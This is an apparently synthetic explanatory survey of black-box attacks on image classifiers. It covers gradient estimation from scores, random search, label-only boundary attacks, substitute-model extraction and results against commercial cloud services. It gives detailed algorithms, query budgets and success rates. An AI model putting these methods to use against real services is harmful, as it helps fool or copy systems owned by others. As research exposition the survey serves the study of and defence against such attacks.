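# Probing a Model Through Queries Without Knowing Its Training Data

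## What a query-only attacker can see and what stays hidden

Many companies sell access to a machine learning model while keeping the model on their own servers. Customers send inputs and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. They can't see the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its code or its training data. Security researchers call this black-box access, and they have shown that a hostile customer can use it to push the model into mistakes, build a copy of it, in some cases work out its parameters, and find out things about its training data. Not seeing the training data hinders some of these attacks more than others.

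In a bird-identification service, for example, a user uploads a photograph and the model (the attacker's target model) returns one of 200 species. The model receives the photograph as a list of numbers. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries.

The attacker repeatedly sends photographs to this service, using all the answers so far to choose the next one. Suppose the first upload comes back as "house sparrow". The attacker lightens the crown a little and sends the picture again. If the answer stays the same, the change was too small or went in the wrong direction. If it switches to "tree sparrow", the two pictures lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, a surface in the space of all images where the model's answer changes. The attacker can next send an image halfway between the two.

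An attacker can usually send only a limited number of queries, called its query budget. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives three common reasons: the API limits the rate, queries cost money, and a flood of odd requests draws attention. An attacker can send unlimited queries to a model that runs on its own machine inside a secure enclave (hardware that keeps the parameters hidden). A malware author trying to evade a victim's detector may be unable to query it at all, and then has to build the attack on another model and hope for transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

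### What comes back

A classifier's API reveals the least when it returns only a hard label, the name of the predicted class. With 200 species, each label gives an attacker at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. An attacker querying variations of one photograph often learns only a single bit per query, which is whether the predicted species has changed.

A more generous API adds confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to its classes. The classifier first computes a raw number $z_i$, a logit, for each class $i$, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

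$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The API may return every $p_i$ (full scores) or only the $k$ largest (top-k scores). Full scores don't determine the exact logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves every $p_i$ unchanged. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore ranks access to raw logits one step above access to full scores. Services with long label lists tend to return top-k scores. Suya and colleagues cite Google's Cloud Vision, which draws on tens of thousands of labels, and Clarifai, which returns scores for at most 200 classes.

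Seeing full scores instead of only labels can help an attacker a lot. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that read full scores succeed almost every time. But more information doesn't always lead to a better attack. When the same group adapted a strong full-score attack to an API that reveals only the top class's score, the adapted attack mostly did worse than an existing one that used only the label.

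Language models return generated text, which contains no obvious score. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) studies the strictest case, in which the attacker sees only the text and no word probabilities. The attacker shows the model two candidate inputs and asks which comes closer to the attacker's goal. The answer provides one bit of information, and the attacker keeps the better candidate and tries again.

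### What the attacker is after

An attacker may only want the model to make an error. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For a target model $f$ and an input $x$ with true class $c(x)$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, such that $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$. A targeted attack is harder because the model must output a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

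Another attacker uses queries to copy a model's behaviour or recover its parameters, which is called model extraction. The attacker usually sends many inputs, collects the answers, and trains a substitute model on the pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and many people do it legitimately with their own models. If the attacker has no real data for the task and has to make up every query, the attack is called data-free extraction.

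Jagielski and colleagues separate two standards for a copy $g$. Accuracy is the probability that the copy is right, $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[g(x)=y]$. Fidelity is the probability that it agrees with the target $f$, mistakes included, $\Pr_{x\sim D}[g(x)=f(x)]$. The training data first matters here because both formulas depend on $D$, a distribution of inputs. An attacker who does not know what sort of photographs the bird service handles cannot tell which photographs the copy has to be good on, or measure how good it is.

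A stricter goal, functional equivalence, doesn't depend on $D$. It requires $g(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input. Queries can't get any closer than this to recovering the parameters. For many networks, they can't reveal the exact values, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a ReLU network, for example, each neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so no query can detect the change.

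*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, distinguishes several attacks that try to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn about the set as a whole, for example what fraction of the records have some sensitive attribute. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what a typical member of a class looks like.

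Progress on one aim helps with the others. An attacker who builds a good substitute can inspect its internals, which makes adversarial examples much easier to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack.

### Three ways of not knowing the training data

"The attacker does not know the training data" can mean at least three different things, and papers often leave open which one they intend.

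An attacker who doesn't know the training data may be missing any of three things. The first is the records, meaning the particular photographs the bird company used. The second is the training distribution, the population those photographs came from, which might be sharp portraits by hobbyists with long lenses or blurry frames from garden cameras, mostly in winter. Inputs that resemble samples from this population are in-distribution, while an input such as a photograph of a lorry is out-of-distribution. The third is the features and classes, meaning what the model takes as input and which answers it can give. The inputs to an image service are mostly obvious, but an attacker querying a model that scores loan applications may have no idea which facts about the applicant count.

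Queries reveal a model's classes much more easily than its features. Jagielski and colleagues say that an attacker can generally infer the classes by sending inputs and noting which labels come back. If a species classifier returns full scores, one query may list every species, but if it returns only hard labels, a rare species stays hidden until some photograph receives that label. The same researchers' preliminary work suggested that not knowing the features is no great obstacle, but they left the question for later.

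A query-only attacker can recover only part of the training distribution. Property inference can reveal a few facts about it, and model inversion can produce some typical images. Suya and colleagues put the number of queries needed for black-box inversion in the millions, which would rule it out for most attackers. That figure is now dated, since *From Head to Tail* (2025) describes an inversion method that needs about 5% of the queries of earlier black-box methods. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues observe that inversion produces images similar in meaning to the training images and does not directly reconstruct them.

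Individual records are the hardest to uncover. Membership inference can test whether a record was in the training data only if the attacker already has that record. Someone who suspects that the bird company took a particular photographer's pictures can test those pictures, but would need a different attack to get a list of what the company took.

For most attacks, the distribution of the training data matters most. Having the company's exact photographs would help someone copying the model, but a fresh set from the same source would help nearly as much. Suya and colleagues similarly define the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's in terms of distributions, because they regard the particular dataset as just a sample.

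### What "black-box" leaves open

The term "black-box" does not specify what an attacker knows about the training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) divides black-box attackers into three very different types. A "non-adaptive" attacker has access to the training distribution and trains a local model on samples from it. An "adaptive" attacker knows nothing about the training but can query the model freely. A "strict" attacker can only record inputs and outputs as they pass and cannot choose the queries.

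Later papers vary even more in what they mean by "black-box". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, define a black-box attack as one made without knowledge of the target's internal structure, which leaves open what the attacker knows about the data. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives its black-box attacker no auxiliary data (data the attacker holds before the attack begins) and uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has samples from the underlying distribution. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) uses "black-box" only to describe access to the model, and the attacker's auxiliary data may include part of the real training set. The same paper notes that much black-box work also assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture. The most restricted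 of these attackers is the "hard black-box" attacker in *Q-FAKER* (2025), a paper on text classifiers, who reads no outputs and gets one attempt.

NIST's 2025 definitions are the closest to an official standard. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training). A black-box attacker has "minimal" knowledge, "and sometimes no knowledge at all", but may have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. Everything in between is gray-box, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly include attackers who hold data distributed identically to the training data. The "non-adaptive black-box" attacker of 2018 is therefore gray-box under these definitions.

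The NIST report is not entirely consistent in its use of "black-box". It lists among black-box attacks a well-known form of membership inference that uses shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains to learn how a model treats records it has and has not seen. A few lines later it mentions that the method requires many samples from the distribution, which makes the attack gray-box by the report's own definition. The slip is understandable, since the literature it summarises uses the term the same way, but a reader can infer very little about the data an attack requires from "black-box" on a paper's title page.

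*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 18 attack techniques that rely on transfer. For most of them, the published tests used local models that shared training data and class labels with the target. Someone attacking a real service would usually have neither.

### Sorting attacks by what the attacker holds

The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues is more useful than the single word because it asks about access and data separately. It has four axes:

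- Query access: the attacker can query interactively before the final attempt, or cannot.
- Output detail: hard label, top-k scores or full scores.
- Quality of auxiliary data: its distribution has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's, in the inputs or in the labels.
- Quantity of auxiliary data: enough to train a useful model, or not.

Attackers can also use pretrained models, such as an image classifier that anyone can download. If an attack uses only such a model, the taxonomy records the amount of auxiliary data as zero and bases the data quality on what the pretrained model was trained on.

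The group placed 164 attacks published between 2014 and 2023 on this grid. Output detail applies only when there are queries, so the grid has 24 cells. Half of them are empty.

| Auxiliary data | No queries | Hard label | Top-k scores | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or none | attacks | attacks | one attack | attacks |
| No overlap, plentiful | empty | empty | empty | empty |
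| Partial overlap, little | attacks | empty | empty | attacks |
| Partial overlap, plentiful | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete overlap, little | attacks | attacks | empty | attacks |
| Complete overlap, plentiful | attacks | attacks | empty | attacks |

Both rows for plentiful data without complete overlap are blank, yet Suya and colleagues call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". Anyone attacking the bird service could download a very large number of bird photographs from the web, but would find it much harder to get samples from the company's private collection. Most of the 164 attacks assume that the attacker has either almost no data or data from the right distribution.

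Some of the gaps in the table result from how the taxonomy classifies attacks. A classifier pretrained on a million photographs from elsewhere retains much of what an attacker could learn from them, but the taxonomy lists an attack that uses it under "little or none". The table therefore somewhat underrepresents attackers with plentiful, partly relevant data. The threshold for "enough" is also loose, because the paper proposes judging it by how close a model trained on the data comes to the target's accuracy but doesn't set a number.

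Two later papers provide evidence about this gap. Jalwana and colleagues wrote a crawler that collected about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google, using the class names of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. They trained local models on up to 25 classes, with roughly 1,000 images per class, and used them to craft perturbations against models trained on ImageNet. Without any queries, the best combination of local models cut the targets' accuracy by 61%. The same four architectures cut it by 72% when they shared the targets' training data and all 1,000 classes. The attack was therefore still fairly effective in the cell for plentiful, partly overlapping data and no queries. However, the overlap was probably large, since pictures found by searching for ImageNet's class names are likely to resemble those in ImageNet.

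The paper also combines scraped images with queries that return only labels, in a small experiment on two-class local models. The attackers blended the scraped images into new ones near the target's decision boundary, had the target label 10,000 of them per class, and trained on the answers. This improved on the query-free attack by 5.1%.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, test whether unrelated images can speed up the hard-label search. They run between 1,000 and 9,000 auxiliary images through a downloaded reference model, record the directions in which it is most sensitive, and restrict the search on the real target to similar directions. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch on 200 species, an ordinary hard-label attack needed a median change of size 1.81 to cause an error. The median fell to 0.58 when 9,000 general ImageNet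 pictures guided the search, and to 0.72 with 1,000 pictures. The method still clearly beat the ordinary attack after the researchers removed every bird class from the auxiliary set. Using photographs of human faces reduced the median to about 0.76.

Under Suya and colleagues' rules, Liu and colleagues' work belongs in the cell for a small amount of partly overlapping data and hard labels. That cell was empty in 2023, as was the neighbouring one for plentiful data. The work does not count as plentiful data because Liu and colleagues describe their auxiliary sets as limited in size, and 9,000 pictures spread over 1,000 classes would be too few to train a good classifier. Neither paper adds anything to the top-k column.

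## Searching for an adversarial example around one input

Suppose the attacker wants the bird service to misread one particular photograph $x$ of a house sparrow. Someone who held the model's parameters would begin with a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from making the mistake. A common choice is the margin

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The margin is positive while the model is right and turns negative once another species overtakes the house sparrow. From the parameters, a computer can work out the gradient of $L$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the photograph's 150,528 values rises. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An attacker who can only send queries has to get the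 same guidance from the model's answers.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the API returns full scores, the attacker can measure the slope directly. They raise one value by a small amount $\sigma$ and query, lower it by $\sigma$ and query again, and compare the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+\sigma e_i) - L(x-\sigma e_i)}{2\sigma}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Each value takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 301,056, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. In 2018, Clarifai's detector of unsafe images cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a single gradient would have cost a little over $700.

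That price comes from Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, who made the estimate far cheaper by changing all the values at once. They draw random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each a full-size image of Gaussian noise, and query on both sides of $x$ along each one. Written for the loss above, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

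For small $\sigma$, each bracket divided by $2\sigma$ is close to $u_i \cdot \nabla L$, the slope along $u_i$. Multiplying that slope by $u_i$ and averaging over random directions gives $\nabla L$, because $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the identity matrix. So the estimate is right on average, no matter how few directions the attacker uses.

Any single estimate is very noisy, though. With $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For 25 directions and 150,528 dimensions, that is 0.013, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The estimate still points very slightly downhill, and over many steps the random errors largely cancel while the small correct part adds up.

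Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy images per estimate, one for each of 25 directions and their opposites. After each estimate, they moved every value in the image by a fixed step, then clipped the result so that no value differed from the original by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against Inception v3, a standard classifier, with a random wrong class as the target for each photograph. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. Computing one full gradient for that model, which takes images 299 pixels square, would have taken 536,406 queries.

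### Random search

An attacker can also do without the gradient. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, pick a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, try adding it to the image and then subtracting it, and keep the change if it helps. The method, SimBA, takes fewer than 20 lines of code. Its weakness, according to Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, is that every step is small and no later step can undo a bad one, since all the directions are perpendicular. Their own attack makes large changes that it can later reverse:

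1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, inside it, reset the shift of each colour to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin falls, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the label changes.

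Each round uses one query. The squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across the image, because a square patch contains more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, changing squares with one sign per colour took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for changing scattered pixels with independent signs.

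Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 10,000 queries and $\epsilon = 0.05$, counting any wrong label as a success. It failed on 0.3% of photographs for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16, an older convolutional model. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, so the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the photographs. These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 11,550 above, because forcing a specific wrong label is much harder. They also date from 2019 and are for convolutional networks, and many newer image classifiers are built differently.

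### Following the boundary when only labels come back

With hard labels, the model nearly always returns "house sparrow" again after a small change to the sparrow photograph, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope. Ilyas and colleagues sent many noisy copies of a candidate image and used the share that received the target label as a makeshift score. The attack worked on 90 of 100 photographs but took a median of 2.7 million queries.

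The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original. At each step, the attacker tries a random change that brings the image closer, keeping it if the label is still different and discarding it if the model returns the original's label.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the rejected proposals, because they show where the boundary lies.

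The attacker first needs a misclassified starting image. If any wrong label will do, they blend the sparrow with random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they use a picture from the target class. The decision boundary crosses the straight line between this image and the original, and the attacker finds the crossing by binary search. They query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the crossing down to 1/1,024 of the line. When Chen and colleagues measure Euclidean distance, they narrow it to a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of the line, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. This takes 26 queries for 150,528 values, and doubling the number of values adds only one or two more.

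At the boundary, labels do reveal a slope. The attacker sends $B$ slightly perturbed copies of the boundary image $x_t$ and computes

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b ,$$

where each $u_b$ is a random unit vector, $\delta$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is still wrong and $-1$ if it has gone back to "house sparrow". Perturbations that point into the wrong class count positively and the others count negatively, so the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the house sparrows. Far from the boundary every $\phi$ would have the same sign and the average would be pure noise, which is why the binary search has to come first. The attacker then steps in the direction $\hat v$, halving the step until the label is wrong, and runs another binary search towards the original. This usually ends at a boundary point closer to the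 sparrow than the last one. The first direction estimate uses 100 queries, and later ones use more.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median Euclidean distance between the original and the adversarial image, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
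| Any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Chosen wrong class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Chosen wrong class | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 6 of 255 brightness levels, and a distance of 0.84 changes each value by about half a level. Targeted attacks make much larger changes. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median change is about 47 levels, which anyone would notice.

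Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 170 queries to fool ResNet-50 within a distance of 5. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, brought its median distance below 5 somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. By this rough estimate, an attacker without scores needs about 6 to 30 times as many queries.

### A score that made the attack worse

Some APIs return only the top label and its score. For an attacker who will accept any error, this is almost as useful as full scores, because the correct class stays on top, with its score visible, until the attack succeeds. Targeted attacks are harder, because an attacker who starts from the sparrow photograph and wants the label "kingfisher" can't see the score for "kingfisher".

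Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class, as the boundary attacks do. They alternated between moving the picture towards the original and raising the target class's score so that it stayed the highest. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of photographs with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times as many as with full scores.

Suya and colleagues tried to improve on this by rebuilding Square Attack along the same lines. The older attack's rule for when to shrink the perturbation, a fixed threshold on the loss, did not work in the rebuilt version, so they used a threshold that halves whenever ten rounds in a row bring no useful progress. They ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible. The rebuilt attack clearly beat the 2018 attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which ignores the score and checks only whether the target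 label is still on top.

An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so the top-score setting can't be harder than the label-only one. The rebuilt attack must have been using its queries badly. A plausible reason is that once the target class ranks first, the attacker only has to bring the image closer to the original. Raising the score helps with that only indirectly, by making room for a later move, whereas the attacker can tell immediately from a label whether a closer image is still classified as the target. Suya and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare a new attack with those that need less information, as well as with its direct rivals. They also think a better design could use the extra score, although their preliminary experiments suggest this won't be easy.

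### Why the training data matters so little here

The procedures above use only a photograph, some random numbers and the target's answers, so they don't require training data. The training data shaped the decision boundary near the sparrow photograph, but the attacker can measure that part of the boundary directly without knowing how it formed. The rest of the boundary is irrelevant to them. Unlike someone copying the whole model, they already have the right input and can check with a single query whether they have succeeded.

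Targeted attacks that begin on the far side of the boundary also need an image that the model already assigns to the target class. A web search will supply one for a kingfisher, but finding one may be harder for an obscure species or a service whose classes the attacker can't list.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a case of this kind on Google Cloud Vision, without knowing how Google had trained the model or on what data. They had no full list of its classes, the scores were not probabilities, and the number of labels returned varied from image to image. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed a change of up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests. A single example can't give a success rate, but it shows that the search can work on a commercial model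 with unknown training data.

Auxiliary data can still help the search use fewer queries by suggesting better directions. Suppose the attacker draws the random directions from a subspace of $k$ dimensions instead of all $d$, and a fraction $\rho$ of the gradient's length lies inside it. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient rises from about $\sqrt{n/d}$ to about $\rho\sqrt{n/k}$, as long as $n$ is much smaller than $k$. With 25 directions, $k = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the cosine increases sixfold, from 0.013 to 0.08, for the same number of queries. The attacker therefore needs to find a small subspace that contains much of the gradient.

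An attacker can use data to choose which directions to search. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues searched along principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. Other researchers have used the gradients of substitute models. The data need not come from the training distribution, as Liu and colleagues showed when they used human faces to attack a bird classifier. An attacker can also reduce the number of queries without data, as Square Attack does by using square-shaped changes, a choice based on general knowledge of how convolutional networks process images.

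Suya and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker can save by also using four ready-made image classifiers. In their test, Square Attack alone needed 2,317 queries on average. The average fell to 117 when they first crafted adversarial examples on the four local models and ran Square Attack only on the images where those examples failed to transfer. Both versions succeeded every time. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that such comparisons leave out the work of training the local models, which is substantial for ImageNet. That objection is fair, but it carries less weight if the attacker can download the models.

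### The same attacks on a cloud service

Most of the success rates above come from models running on the researchers' own machines. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* that this makes the attacks look more effective than they are. Published work reports success rates over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and Wu et al. attribute part of that success to mistakes in how researchers send the queries. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), a longer paper by the same three researchers, describes the experiments in detail.

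Their complaint is that researchers add the perturbation at a point in the process that a customer can't reach:

- Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, another commercial service, accept images as JPEG files. JPEG compression throws away fine detail, and some of the perturbation goes with it. Many local tests skip this step and feed the altered numbers straight to the model.
- A cloud service shrinks a large photograph to the model's input size before classifying it. Some researchers add the perturbation after the shrinking, which assumes they know that size and leaves them far fewer values to search. A 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million values, about 240 times as many as a 224-pixel image.
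- At least one attack, Bandits, sends images with pixel values below 0 or above 255 while it estimates gradients. A real service would refuse them.

The attacker makes these mistakes because they don't know how the service handles an uploaded file, and none of the mistakes are related to training data.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an image-classification service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that offers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. They attacked it with SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits. Bandits is a successor to the 2018 random-direction method and exploits the similarity between gradients at successive steps. They used 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, with at most 1,000 queries per image and $\epsilon = 0.05$, and ran the same attacks on local copies of the models.

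Square Attack succeeded less often on the service than locally and needed more queries. Bandits' performance dropped much more. When the service shrinks a photograph, it samples only some of the original pixels, so changing the others doesn't affect the output, and Bandits estimates the gradient poorly. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time, both on the service and locally.

The 5% is weak evidence about cloud services, since SimBA failed just as often on the local models. The tight query budget is a more likely cause. The version in this test changes one pixel at a time, so 1,000 queries alter only a tiny part of the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a different version of SimBA with 10,000 queries and a limit on total distance instead, and it succeeded on 64.5% to 92.1% of photographs, depending on the model.

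The drops for Square Attack and Bandits are better evidence, because Wu and colleagues held the budget and the perturbation limit constant. But DeepAPI is a stand-in that runs well-known public models, and the researchers used the commercial services only to measure response times. An attacker may also be able to avoid some of the loss from resizing by guessing the model's input size and uploading a picture of that size, since a few sizes are very common.

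Wu and colleagues point out that time is another obstacle. A local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries per second, while a cloud API typically takes half a second to two seconds per query. At that rate, 1,000 queries in sequence take 8 to 33 minutes. Testing the three attacks on the three models with just 100 images took 120 hours.

However, their own results make this obstacle look smaller. Cloud providers spread requests over many machines, so an attacker can send queries in parallel. Google Cloud Vision took 0.45 seconds to answer one query and 1.12 seconds to answer 20 sent together. Imagga gained much less, taking 1.7 seconds for one query and 22 seconds for 20. On DeepAPI, attacking many images at once cut the total time by a factor of about five, with no significant effect on the success rate or queries per image. A provider can still watch for large numbers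 of nearly identical images, which all of these searches produce.

Attackers can also avoid the long search on commercial services by crafting adversarial examples on another model. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% with this method on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using two queries per image.

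## Training a substitute on synthetic queries

An attacker who wants to craft adversarial examples on a substitute model can download one for common tasks. For other tasks, work before 2016 assumed that the attacker would collect and label a training set, often with tens of thousands of examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, instead generated nearly all of the inputs synthetically and labelled them by querying the target. This was the first practical attack on a remotely hosted neural network without access to its internals or training set, and it needs only hard labels.

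### The algorithm

Suppose the target reads handwritten digits. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of seed images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Pick a type of model for the substitute that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every image that has no label yet to the target and record the answer.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
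5. Make one new image from each image in the set by changing every pixel slightly, add the new images to the set, and go back to step 3.

In step 5, the attacker chooses the changes with the substitute's Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class score changes as each pixel value rises. If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho .$$

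Here $\tilde O(x)$ is the label the target gave $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]$ is the row of the Jacobian for that label. The sgn function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly $\lambda$. The attacker can compute all of this because they own the substitute.

For example, suppose the target labels a three-pixel image $x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$ as "7", and the current substitute gives "7" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, which is 0.49 for this image. The probability changes at rates of 0.50, −0.25 and 0.12 as the three pixels rise, so the signs are +1, −1 and +1. Changing each pixel by $\lambda = 0.1$ in the direction of its sign gives the new image $(0.3, 0.6, 0.6)$ and raises the substitute's probability for "7" to 0.57. The attacker then queries the target with the new image. If the target returns "7", the substitute was right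 about the direction. If it returns "1", the target's decision boundary runs between the two images, and the next round of training will move the substitute's boundary accordingly.

Once the substitute is good enough, the attacker uses it to craft adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x c(x,y)),$$

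where $c$ is a cost that rises as the substitute becomes less sure of the correct label $y$. In the example, this reverses the three signs. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, and with pixels kept between 0 and 1, the image becomes $(0, 1, 0.2)$ and the substitute's probability for "7" falls to 0.29. The attacker then sends the image to the target and hopes that it makes the same mistake.

A search around one input needs new queries for every image. With a substitute, the attacker queries the target only during training and can then alter as many images as they like. The number of queries grows quickly with the number of training rounds, though, because each round doubles the training set. With $n$ seeds, $\rho$ rounds take $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries, so 100 seeds and ten rounds take 102,400.

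Papernot and colleagues reduced the number of queries by letting the set double for only the first $\sigma$ rounds and then stepping from $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. The total is then $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ queries, or 3,600 with $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$. They also found that switching the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds helps. In a test on a local network, this raised the share of test images on which substitute and target agreed from 78% to 89%, or to 83% when combined with the reduced sampling. Their explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the permitted range. Another plausible reason is that a positive step leads towards images that the substitute assigns to the same label with more confidence, while a negative step leads towards the boundary, where new labels are more informative.

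### Results on three commercial services

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, a service that automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 examples from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. After 36 hours, the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy but gave no information about the classifier's architecture or how it had been trained.

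They then ran the attack twice, with different seed sets. The first was 150 images from MNIST's test portion, which came from the same distribution as the target's training data but were not used to train it. The second was 100 digits they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad. Both runs went through six rounds with $\lambda = 0.1$. The last column gives the share of 10,000 altered test images that MetaMind's model misclassified at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

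| Seeds | Queries | Substitute accuracy on seeds alone | Substitute accuracy after six rounds | Target misreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

Using hand-drawn seeds lowered the substitute's accuracy by 14 points but transfer by only 5.5. Some of that loss may be due to having fewer seeds, and so fewer queries, rather than to the seeds' different source. The substitute didn't have to read digits well for the attack to work. It misclassified a third of ordinary test images, but the examples it produced still fooled the target more than three quarters of the time. A substitute meant to replace the target would need to be much more accurate.

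Simpler substitutes did even better against models that Amazon and Google had trained on the same digits. With 100 MNIST test images as seeds and 800 queries, a logistic regression (a model that only weighs and adds up the pixels) produced examples that fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and both refinements, the rate for Google rose to 97.72%. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was also a logistic regression, which is easy to imitate and fool.

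These rates depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of 255 brightness levels, while the ImageNet attacks described above mostly allowed 13. People can still read a digit through that much grey noise, but a photograph would look badly damaged. On a locally trained digit model, the group's examples worked 85% of the time with a change of 0.5 and 22% with a change of 0.25.

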